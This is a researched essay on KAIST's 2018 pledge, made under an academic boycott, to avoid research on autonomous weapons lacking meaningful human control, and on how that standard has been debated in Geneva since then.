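# KAIST's 2018 Pledge Against Autonomous Weapons Lacking Meaningful Human Control

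## The research centre and the report that caused alarm, February to March 2018

In April 2018 KAIST, a state-run research university in South Korea, promised to do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, made the promise in response to a boycott by more than fifty AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They had announced that they would stop working with the university because it had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) includes their letter and the full list of names. The dispute began with a newspaper article, and much of what people later believed about the centre came from misreading it.

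KAIST, whose initials once stood for Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, had about 60 professors working on AI at the time, according to the background notes to the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised the boycott and called KAIST "the MIT of Korea". Hanwha Systems makes defence electronics such as radar and command systems, and belongs to Hanwha Group, a conglomerate that began in 1952 as Korea Explosives Co.

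### Autonomous weapons and the campaign against them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots". Weapons that fit the definition at least loosely have existed for decades. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 17 systems that defend armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets. All of them detect, select and engage the rocket without a human decision, because there is far too little time for one. South Korea is one of the nine countries that make them. Guided missiles are a doubtful case, because a person normally assigns the target before launch.

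The researchers feared machines that would choose people as targets. They appealed to the standard of "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real and not merely nominal control over selecting and attacking targets. The term has no agreed legal definition.

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter, released at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare materials or a great deal of money, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. In August 2017 more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, sent the United Nations a similar letter, warning of a "third revolution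 in warfare" after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Formal talks began in November 2017, and the next round was due on 9 April 2018. By then 22 states had called for a pre-emptive ban. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents could block a ban, and Russia had already refused to support one.

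South Korea was not among the 22, though its diplomats had voiced similar worries. At the 2015 meeting they said they were "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, later quoted that statement to the country's foreign minister. A KAIST representative had given a presentation at the 2016 CCW meeting.

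### The centre and its four projects

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun's article in The Korea Times that month, cited a Hanwha press officer as saying that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the company would send its own staff as each subject required. The officer listed four tasks: an AI-based command system, a navigation algorithm for an unmanned submarine, an aircrew training system, and an object-tracking technique. Hanwha aimed to finish all four by the end of the year.

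The technology site New Atlas, which took its information from the university, reproduced KAIST's own, slightly fuller wording in *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons*. There the submarine work is described as "composite navigation algorithms for mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles", the command system is for decisions as well as command, and the tracking project also covers recognition.

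None of these projects is a weapon, and a ten-month schedule fits software prototypes better than finished arms. Flight training has little to do with the decision to fire, but tracking and recognition are closely tied to it, because a machine that picks its own targets must first find and identify them. A surveillance camera needs the same ability. How such software is eventually used depends on the equipment an arms company connects it to, and the partners' published descriptions, a phrase for each project, do not specify that equipment.

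### The Korea Times article and its readers

Jun began by reporting that the partners had launched a project on AI technologies for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", a phrase Jun did not attribute to anyone. Three paragraphs later, Jun defined AI arms as weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control" and said people rank them with gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Jun's examples were a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, unmanned submarines equipped with AI, and armed quadcopters. Jun then returned to the centre and listed its four tasks, which did not include a missile or a quadcopter.

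The article was easy to misread because its headline referred to AI weapons, its first sentence described the partners as being in a race for autonomous arms, and it listed a submarine both among its general examples and among the centre's projects. The South China Morning Post republished it under the headline *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons*.

In their open letter, Walsh and his co-signatories quoted the first sentence nearly word for word but introduced it as the reported "goals" of the centre, turning a reporter's framing into the partners' stated aim. They did not quote the line about human control. In *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Walsh also told Times Higher Education that he had been advised of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre, including a submarine. The number and the submarine both match Hanwha's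 list, so these were most likely the same four tasks under a more alarming name.

Journalists went further. In Fortune's *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, Meyer (2018) cited local news as saying that the project aimed to create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. This applies Hanwha's deadline for its four tasks to Jun's general examples. Scroll.in's *Artificial Intelligence experts call for boycott of South Korea university* combines the opening sentence with the definition, and so describes the centre's goal as developing technology for weapons that kill without human control. After the boycott ended, Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) still cited Korean media as suggesting that the centre was working on armed quadcopters.

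Finally, the boycotters made the mistake themselves. In their 9 April press release announcing the end of the boycott, which Conn reproduced, they referred to reports that KAIST was "joining the global competition" by developing weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control". This was their gravest description of the centre, and they published it after Shin had denied it and they had accepted his denial. The Engineer, a British trade magazine, repeated the words without the quotation marks, so its readers could not tell that they came from another source.

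It is harder to establish whether the partners themselves spoke of autonomous arms. In the fragments of KAIST's announcement that the Campaign quoted, the centre's goal is to "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". But Park wrote in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, an April article in The Korea Times, that the partners had announced in a press release that they were joining the global competition for autonomous arms. If that is right, Jun was paraphrasing them, and the boycotters had good reason to treat Jun's sentence as a statement of aims. However, Park's wording is so close to Jun's that it may come from the newspaper's earlier story. Park added that Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, had talked of combining AI with existing "weapons systems", which could still leave every decision to fire to a human operator.

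The documents that would settle the matter are missing. KAIST removed its notice of the opening ceremony from its website, for reasons Park described as unknown, and the original Korean release does not seem to be online. The university and the company may also have issued separate texts, one blander than the other. The four projects are well attested, since KAIST and Hanwha described them independently in much the same terms. Park's sentence is the only evidence of an announced plan to build autonomous weapons, but none of the surviving fragments from February contains an assurance that the centre would not build them.

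### The charges against Hanwha

Walsh told Times Higher Education that KAIST's choice of partner posed "serious warning signs". In their closing press release, the boycotters attributed cluster munitions and a robotic sentry gun to Hanwha Systems, but other companies had made them.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area. More than a hundred states have signed a convention that prohibits them, but South Korea has not. Several news reports said Hanwha Systems made cluster munitions. Sohn (2018), in *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott*, called it one of the country's top two manufacturers, and TRT World's *AI researchers end ban* described it similarly. In Park's report, a Hanwha Systems spokesman denied this and said the maker was Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company.

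Norwegian records support him. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, refuses to invest in makers of certain weapons. The boycotters cited its exclusion of "Hanwha", but the finance ministry's decision, as DefenceTalk reported it, named Hanwha Corporation. That exclusion dated from 2008 and was still in force during the boycott. In 2021, Hanwha Corporation told the fund's ethics council that a separate company, KDI, had taken over the cluster munitions business and that it had sold its whole stake in KDI at the end of 2020, according to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021). Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, accepted the recommendation in *Decisions on exclusion and revoking of exclusion*, published on 29 September 2021 according to the Council on Ethics' *Hanwha Corp revocation of exclusion*.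 The Norwegian pension company KLP, which had also excluded Hanwha Corporation in 2008, readmitted it in November 2025 and explained its reasons in *Decision to re-include companies* (2025). In 2018, then, the charge was true of the parent group of KAIST's partner but not of the partner itself.

The SGR-A1 sentry gun is a turret with cameras, heat and motion sensors and a machine gun. Samsung Techwin developed it in the 2000s to guard the border with North Korea. The company later became part of Hanwha and is now Hanwha Aerospace. The boycotters described the gun as "a fully autonomous weapon" that Hanwha Systems "builds". According to SIPRI, the army had retired it by 2017.

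Whether the gun could fire on its own has long been disputed. The debate on autonomous weapons distinguishes between having a human "in the loop", where the machine finds a target and waits for a person's command before it fires, and having a human "on the loop", where it can fire by itself while a person watches and may stop it. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) judged that reliable reports placed the SGR-A1 in the "on the loop" group. He cited a study by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, and a 2007 remark by the leader of the Samsung team that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green inferred from the word "should" that the robot was able to decide, though one word is weak evidence for that. Samsung Techwin denied that the gun could fire on its own, insisting in 2007 that a person had to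 engage a key before firing. In 2010 a spokesman stated that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green conceded that nobody outside the company could be sure, and added that it could hardly have admitted to the capability if it existed.

Two other accounts, one from before Velez-Green's essay and one from after it, tend to support Samsung. SIPRI's researchers found that the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over, issued a warning and decided whether to shoot; each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. A different South Korean gun, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, was originally designed to run the whole sequence alone, but DODAAM added safeguards after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2012), which belongs to the Campaign and had no motive to play down the danger, called the Samsung sentry a "precursor" to a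 fully autonomous weapon and said that it fires "if a human grants the command". The sentry may still have had a hidden automatic mode, but the boycotters stated as fact something that the evidence leaves uncertain.

### Unanswered enquiries

On 5 March 2018, two weeks after the opening, the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, with copies to Shin and the country's ambassador in Geneva. She kept closer to the known facts than many later accounts of the centre. She quoted KAIST's announcement, named two of the projects, the command system and the tracking technology, and asked for clarification "about the weaponization of these systems" and about reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. She asked the government to explain itself at the April meeting in Geneva, including how it thought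 people should keep control over individual attacks. She also urged it to adopt a national policy and legislation against such weapons and to work for a treaty.

Walsh told Times Higher Education that he had been seeking clarity about the centre since early March. He had not received a satisfactory answer by the time he and his colleagues wrote their open letter. The letter, dated that month, refers to assurances "which we have sought but not received".

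## The boycott and its end, April 2018

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who signed the open letter, described its origins to Hsu for the Discover magazine article *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. Walsh and the Campaign had both written to Shin and, as far as Russell knew, had received no reply. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and asked colleagues to sign. As the first enquiries dated from early March, he probably drafted the letter in the second half of the month. Russell also sent his own enquiry to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST, who apparently knew nothing of the Hanwha contract because the university had signed it after he left office.

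### The terms

The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* declared a boycott of "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin assured the signatories that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not, for example, visit the university, host its researchers or contribute to any project involving it.

That was the boycott's only condition, and Shin could meet it with a statement. The condition applied only to the centre, although the boycott covered the whole university. The signatories did not ask KAIST to end its contract with Hanwha, publish the contract or let anyone inspect the work. They also urged KAIST to work on uses of AI that "improve and not harm human lives", which would rule out far more military research, but they did not make this a condition for ending the boycott.

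They repeated the 2015 and 2017 letters' warnings about a new kind of warfare and about terrorists and despots, and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for restraint. Walsh said in the launch press release, which Conn quoted, that an arms race had already begun and that KAIST would accelerate it. He said prototypes were under development in the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

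### The signatories

The posted letter carries 57 names, including Walsh's, but the press release that ended the boycott gives the number of signatories as 56, possibly because it leaves out Walsh as the organiser. All 57 were professors. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had pioneered deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber directed a Swiss AI laboratory, and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years.

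The list reaches 30 countries by counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately from mainland China. Thirty-seven of the signatories worked in Europe and only four in the United States, and no country had more than four. This even spread across countries and Russell's account of Walsh asking people to sign suggest that the group was hand-picked, unlike the thousands who had signed the 2015 letter. Five signatories worked in East Asia, but none in South Korea. A Korean academic would have found the boycott's terms much harder to keep, since they covered every joint project with one of the country's leading universities.

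Times Higher Education described the signatories as coming from Cambridge, Cornell, Berkeley and 52 other institutions, but the institutions themselves had not committed to the boycott. Walsh posted the letter with a notice that it did not represent his university's position, and the signatories' colleagues remained free to work with KAIST.

### Why a university was easier to press than an arms company

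*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains campaigns of this kind by bargaining power, the ability to inflict losses on the other side if it refuses to agree while bearing one's own. AI researchers had considerable bargaining power because they were scarce. Belfield had mainly employees in mind, such as the Google staff who protested that same April against their company's work for the Pentagon and could threaten to resign. The boycott's signatories did not work at KAIST and could withhold only their cooperation, but a research university depends on cooperation for joint projects, staff exchanges and its reputation among foreign academics. KAIST had a reputation to protect, as it ranked 46th in one world ranking of universities and 95th in another.

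Hanwha Systems did not need any of this from the boycotters. It sold command systems and guided weapons to armed forces, and Belfield noted that companies with a few large clients are less sensitive to public opinion than companies serving consumers. Its parent group had kept making cluster munitions through ten years of exclusion by Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The boycotters therefore put pressure on KAIST, which had something to lose from a boycott.

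A later survey gives some idea of how far the boycott might have spread. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 58% of the machine-learning researchers who responded strongly opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation decided to do such work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer might have acted on these answers, but KAIST had reason to fear that more researchers would join the boycott. On average, respondents slightly favoured work on military logistics, and only 6% strongly opposed it. Because they objected to a particular kind of weapon, a university could satisfy most of them and keep much of its defence research.

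### Publication and KAIST's reply

Walsh released the letter on Wednesday 4 April, five days before the CCW talks opened in Geneva. He said he hoped the boycott would "add urgency" to the talks, so he was addressing diplomats as well as KAIST.

According to Times Higher Education, KAIST issued its denial after the magazine asked for comment, and the magazine included it in its first report, dated 4 April. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, said KAIST responded "within hours" of the announcement. Shin's statement was in the Korean press on Thursday 5 April, and Walsh later spoke of assurances given the day after the launch. These accounts are compatible if KAIST answered the foreign press first and issued its general statement the next day.

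It is less clear whether Shin was responding to the boycott or to reporters. Walsh had been asking privately for about a month without getting a satisfactory answer. KAIST answered within hours of the story becoming public, before the boycott could have prevented a visit or a joint paper. Bad publicity probably influenced KAIST more than the loss of any collaboration, though the letter would have attracted far less publicity without such well-known signatories.

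Shin said he was "saddened" by the boycott. He denied that KAIST intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots", and promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He said the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST's part was to educate researchers and give advice. He also sent the denial to the signatories. *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott* reported that some had replied, thanking the university for clarifying the matter.

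On this account, KAIST had nothing to give up and only needed to clear up a misunderstanding. The account deserves more credit than most of the foreign coverage gave it, because none of the four announced projects was a weapon. But KAIST let the misunderstanding last when it could have explained all this in March, when Walsh asked.

According to Park, KAIST said on the Thursday that it would continue its cooperation with Hanwha and its research on defence technologies. Park's article in The Korea Times ran under the line that KAIST "vows to develop 'AI weapons'". Park criticised KAIST rather than the foreign academics. The university's press release had presented Hanwha Systems as merely an "IT firm", but Park noted that the company's own description of its business included guided weapons. Park also pointed out that KAIST had signed an agreement with the South Korean army only a month earlier.

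### Walsh's doubts and the withdrawal

Walsh did not call off the boycott immediately. He told Times Higher Education that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered" and that he would consult his co-signatories. Meyer reported that Walsh told CNN he still had "a few question marks" but that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately. He was more positive with Reuters, calling the quick reply a success and saying KAIST had made "two significant concessions" by agreeing not to develop autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control.

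Walsh's most specific doubt was about the unmanned submarine. He told Reuters that it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful human control of a vehicle that was underwater and unable to communicate. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so operators largely lose contact with a submerged craft. If the submarine were armed, operators would have to choose its targets before it dived, or it would have to come up and wait for an order, or it would decide alone. KAIST and Hanwha had announced only a navigation algorithm, so Walsh's concern was about weapons the submarine might carry later, which Shin's statement did not address.

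By Thursday Walsh had replied to Shin's letter without confirming that the boycott would end. On Monday 9 April, as the Geneva talks opened, the signatories ended the boycott. In their press release, they cited KAIST's "swift and clear commitment to the responsible use of artificial intelligence" in developing weapons, and said they would again visit, host and work with its researchers. The boycott had lasted five days, and neither side named a visit or project stopped by it. Neither the press release nor Walsh's closing statement mentioned the submarine.

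In the statement that New Atlas published, Walsh called the action "an overnight success". He contrasted the private request made more than a month earlier with the public assurance that followed the announcement. He could accept KAIST's terms fairly easily because he had never opposed all military uses of AI. He called clearing a minefield "a perfect job for a robot" because no one should risk life or limb doing it. He drew the line at letting a machine decide who lives and who dies, and KAIST had promised not to cross it.

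The two parties described the settlement differently. In *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*, Sohn reported KAIST as saying that the researchers had withdrawn after it gave a clear assurance that "AI-based weapons would not be developed". Walsh, quoted in Defence Connect's *AI and robotics researchers drop university boycott*, was pleased that KAIST would ensure human control of "any AI-based weapon that will be developed", which leaves open the possibility of AI weapons that the first account rules out. The first account may be Sohn's loose paraphrase, since it goes well beyond Shin's statement and is hard to reconcile with KAIST's plan to continue with Hanwha.

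Human Rights Watch (2018) told delegates in Geneva on the opening day of their meeting that it was "appropriate and useful" for the issue to have made headlines just before they met. It also told them that KAIST had rejected such weapons on ethical and other grounds.

Some signatories were more guarded than Walsh. Russell told Hsu that, unless KAIST repudiated the contract, this was "the best we could hope for", and that many signatories thought they would need to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. Bengio was satisfied for the time being. He thought boycotts were worth using again, even if they didn't always work, because they taught governments and organisations about the moral side of AI. The South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’* described the researchers as "having confirmed" that the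 laboratory would not develop such weapons, though they had only Shin's assurance, which was all they had asked for.

### Objections to boycotting a whole university

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory's research. Crowder (2018), quoting the remark from Science in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, conceded that Arkin might have a point. But Crowder expected little from the UN talks and wondered whether only extreme actions could slow the weapons' development. Russell also admitted to "misgivings" about boycotts in general, but he made an exception for this one because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against these weapons.

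Arkin's objection has force. Hanwha had spoken of 25 KAIST researchers taking part in the centre, but the boycott would have cut off everyone else at the university too, including people who knew nothing about it. Still, a narrower boycott would have achieved little, because foreign academics were unlikely to be working with a defence centre that had opened six weeks earlier, and the president of the whole university was the person who could give the assurance. The boycott was also short and its condition easy to meet, which kept the harm to bystanders small. A long boycott on the same terms would have been harder to defend.

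### Whether KAIST changed course

The evidence is weak for the claim in Hsu's headline that the boycott "terminated" a killer robot project. KAIST kept its contract, as Russell acknowledged, and announced no change to any of the four projects. It also replied to the boycott within hours, which suggests that its plans had not changed. It could hardly have negotiated its way out of an agreement with an arms company to build an autonomous weapon that quickly, but it could state what it already intended. Shin said that he was "reaffirming" KAIST's position, although no earlier public statement of it has come to light.

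The month of silence is the best evidence that KAIST's assurance was a real concession. If KAIST gave up nothing by offering it, it is odd that Walsh could not get it by asking privately. He took the contrast between the private and the public request as a sign of "the power of the scientific community". But the president's office may simply not have got round to answering a foreign professor until the press called. It is also possible that the partners had not yet decided how far the tracking or submarine work would go. In that case the boycott ruled out an option they had left open, and KAIST did change course, though nobody outside could see it.

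KAIST probably already intended what it pledged, but it probably would not have said so publicly without the boycott. The boycott's effect on the university's later conduct depended on whether anyone held KAIST to its word, as Russell and other signatories said they would need to do.

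## What the pledge says and leaves out

Newspapers printed different parts of Shin's statement, but the parts overlap enough to piece together most of the English text. Shin denied "any intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems" or killer robots. In the passage Conn reproduced, Shin stressed that the centre had no such plans either, and that its research activities "do not target individual attacks". He listed the centre's aims as algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and described KAIST's role as "educating the researchers and providing consultation". A single sentence contained the commitment that ended the boycott. KAIST "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", he wrote, "including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

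### The denial and the promise

Only that last sentence is a promise. The denial describes what KAIST intended in April 2018, and a university can change its intentions without breaking its word. But the denial covers more weapons, because Shin denied any plan for lethal autonomous weapons and promised to avoid research only on those lacking meaningful human control. The difference matters if people can keep such control over an autonomous weapon, as many governments think they can. For example, a commander might set the area, the hours and the type of target in advance and leave the rest to the machine. KAIST could start research on such a weapon and still keep the promise.

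Shin promised more than the open letter demanded. Walsh and his co-signatories had asked that the centre not "develop" these weapons. Shin's pledge covered the whole university and ruled out research, which starts earlier than development and may never lead to a product. He repeated their phrase "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", whose meaning is uncertain.

Shin's wording lists weapons as a research activity, which leaves unclear what kind of research he ruled out. If he meant research *on* such weapons, the pledge also bars studying how to detect or jam them, which he probably didn't intend. If he meant research *towards* them, the pledge depends on the purpose of the work, which KAIST itself is best placed to judge.

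The category "counter to human dignity" is even vaguer. The word "including" implies that it covers more than autonomous weapons, but Shin named nothing else. Opponents of these weapons often argue that a machine's decision to kill someone violates that person's dignity. If Shin had this argument in mind, the phrase may narrow his promise, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets without a human decision does not violate anyone's dignity.

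Shin was probably borrowing the phrase "individual attacks" from the arms-control debate. In its March letter, copied to him, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked how South Korea would keep meaningful human control "over individual attacks", meaning each separate use of force. If he meant the same thing, he was saying that the centre did not work on the decision to strike. He may have meant only that the centre was not working on ways to attack individual people, a denial that would not cover weapons aimed at ships or tanks.

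### The missing projects

Shin's list of aims leaves out the command system and the object-tracking technology, the two projects the Campaign had asked about. It includes logistics, which was not one of the four projects, unless he meant the command system. He was not hiding the two projects, because KAIST named all four to reporters that same week, as the Reuters report in the Taipei Times shows. But he did not say whether anyone would turn the two into weapons, and they were the closest of the four to choosing and attacking targets.

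The description of KAIST's role is hard to reconcile with Hanwha's announcement that 25 of the university's researchers would take part. If KAIST professors only taught and advised, Hanwha's staff would write the algorithms, and a promise about research KAIST "conducts" would not cover that work.

Shin wrote that he was reaffirming KAIST's position when he made the denial and, in the version Reuters quoted, when he made the promise too. If the promise restated existing policy, KAIST must have thought its current projects complied with it, including those on tracking and command. This is the best available clue to how the university understood the promise. It suggests that KAIST thought it could develop military software that recognises objects, as long as it was not building an autonomous weapon.

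### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. British officials had given assurances that people would stay in control of weapons, but this could mean only that a person switched the machine on. Article 36 therefore added "meaningful" and asked for such control over each attack. Control over each attack matters because the law of war requires commanders to judge attacks one by one: whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and what precautions they can take. Someone who releases a machine over a whole province for a week can't make those judgements.

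Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the idea of meaningful human control more fully in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They started from the claims that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have control. They concluded that the technology must be predictable and reliable, that the user must have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, that a person must be able to act in time, and that someone must be accountable.

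The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account of meaningful human control in February 2018, weeks before the boycott. It has two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that keeps firing at surrendering soldiers fails this condition because its users have a reason to stop and it does not respond to that reason. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

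On this account, a well-designed system might satisfy both conditions without an operator approving each shot, and a system whose operator does approve each shot might still fail because the operator doesn't understand it. The account also matters for a university, since the person who understands the system may be its designer.

South Korea's diplomats said at the CCW in 2015 that they were wary of weapons that removed meaningful human control "from the operation loop", citing malfunctions, ethical concerns and a possible gap in accountability. The phrase suggests that they wanted a person involved while the weapon was running, and not only when engineers designed it or a commander sent it out. Shin's promise was therefore close to a worry that his government had already expressed, though the government's wariness fell well short of renouncing such weapons.

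The United States prefers a different standard. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to deploy a system, without controlling its individual attacks. A KAIST researcher could therefore work on a weapon that met the American standard but failed Article 36's.

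### The Geneva text in 2026

Eight years after the boycott, states were still arguing about the wording. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. At informal consultations in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow for meaningful human control or for the draft's own standard. Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, gave that standard as "context appropriate human judgment and control". By July the draft required "human judgement and control" and specified measures to implement it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep those measures and argued that human control could not be meaningful without testing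 and reliability requirements.

In September the phrase became "control and human judgment". Because "human" no longer came directly before "control", the phrase could be read to mean that limits built into the software might count. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The version of 3 September allowed them to do so directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during the weapon's use, which is a much looser standard than control over each attack.

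The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, although its members had not agreed on what its references to control and human judgment required. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control, as another United Nations transcript shows. It added that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research and development. When the chair presented the report the following week, Russia said each state should decide for itself what form control takes, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

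In November the CCW's review conference agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a target of 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed a mandate for one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. That same week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still called for "meaningful human control", but the states' September formula had omitted the word "meaningful". KAIST's promise therefore depends on a standard that campaigners and the Red Cross still use but governments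 have not defined.

The chair of the Geneva talks recorded that a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because of what it "is capable of" doing, whatever purpose its designers had. Shin's denial was only about purpose. A laboratory with no intention of developing an autonomous weapon could still build something that met the chair's test.

### An example: tracking software

Suppose KAIST researchers write a program that finds vehicles in a video feed, labels them by type and tracks them. They give it to a company, which fits it to an armed drone two years later. The centre's tracking project makes this hypothetical case relevant.

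KAIST has kept its promise under a narrow reading, whatever the drone does, because KAIST did research on computer vision and somebody else built the weapon. A broader reading also covers research that supplies a function the weapon needs, such as recognising targets, which a drone must be able to do to select them itself. Even under that reading, KAIST has broken its promise only if the finished weapon lacks meaningful human control, which depends on the operator.

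In the easiest case, the program marks a vehicle. The operator studies the picture, checks it against other information, and has a minute or more to refuse. The operator chooses the target, so KAIST has kept its promise on either reading.

If the operator still had to approve every strike but had only three seconds per target, with forty marked vehicles on the screen, Roff and Moyes would hardly call this control. Crick (2026) similarly argues in *Human rights in the loop* that people who review automated decisions of any kind need real permission and practical power to act on their own judgement in the time available. On the broad reading, KAIST would probably have contributed to a weapon of the kind it renounced, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a human in the loop.

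In the final case, no one approves the drone's attacks. A commander draws a box on a map, and the drone attacks anything inside it that the program labels as a tank. The chair in Geneva distinguished between a particular group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as one formation, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. The drone chooses from a class, so it is an autonomous weapon. No person controls its individual attacks either, so on Article 36's standard and the broad reading, KAIST has broken its promise. A government that considers limits set beforehand to be sufficient control could disagree.

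The program is identical in all three cases. On the broad reading, whether the university has kept its word depends on choices that a company and an army make after KAIST's researchers have finished. An army could also later remove safeguards like the ones DODAAM added to its Super aEgis II gun. Walsh had a similar worry about programming weapons to behave ethically, and told Times Higher Education that "there's no program that can't be hacked" and that bad actors would remove any safeguards.

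Neither reading is satisfactory. The narrow one would let KAIST supply every part of an autonomous weapon as long as it didn't do the final assembly. The broad one would make KAIST answerable for uses it could not have foreseen and cast suspicion on a good deal of ordinary computer vision research. A reasonable middle course is to ask what KAIST knew or should have expected when it did the work. This test would allow a general method published in a journal but not a tracker tuned to a client's attack drone. Software written with an arms company falls between these cases, and the researchers would at least have to ask what it was for. Shin's wording neither requires nor rules out this test.

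### What Shin left open

Shin did not define an autonomous weapon or meaningful human control, and he did not mention components or dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. He offered no inspection of the centre and no reports on its projects, and he named no penalty for a breach and no committee to decide doubtful cases. He also did not say how long the promise would last or whether it bound later presidents. Because the pledge was a president's press statement and not a university statute, a successor could drop it without a vote or never mention it.

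It would be unfair to expect all of this from a statement issued within a day or so, when the open letter had asked only for an assurance. Governments that had three years and 30 days of formal meetings left some of the same gaps. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found that the Geneva framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They recommended continuous legal review of systems that someone has materially modified. Under that recommendation, the drone in the example would be reviewed when the company fitted the tracker.

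A short public promise can also work without any of these mechanisms. If KAIST broke its word, Walsh could organise another boycott, with a stronger case because the university would have been dishonest as well as careless. The pledge's vagueness may even help, because a detailed agreement would have given KAIST's lawyers definitions to work around. A president who has publicly renounced "killer robots" would find it embarrassing to argue that his university had built only the targeting system.

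However, the threat works only if outsiders learn of a breach and agree that it is one. Both would probably happen if KAIST unveiled an armed robot that chose its own targets. A tracking program inside a company's product is much harder to detect, since military customers keep such details secret, and the signatories might well disagree about whether it broke the pledge. The pledge therefore gives KAIST a strong reason to avoid building a complete autonomous weapon, but a much weaker reason to refuse work on its parts.

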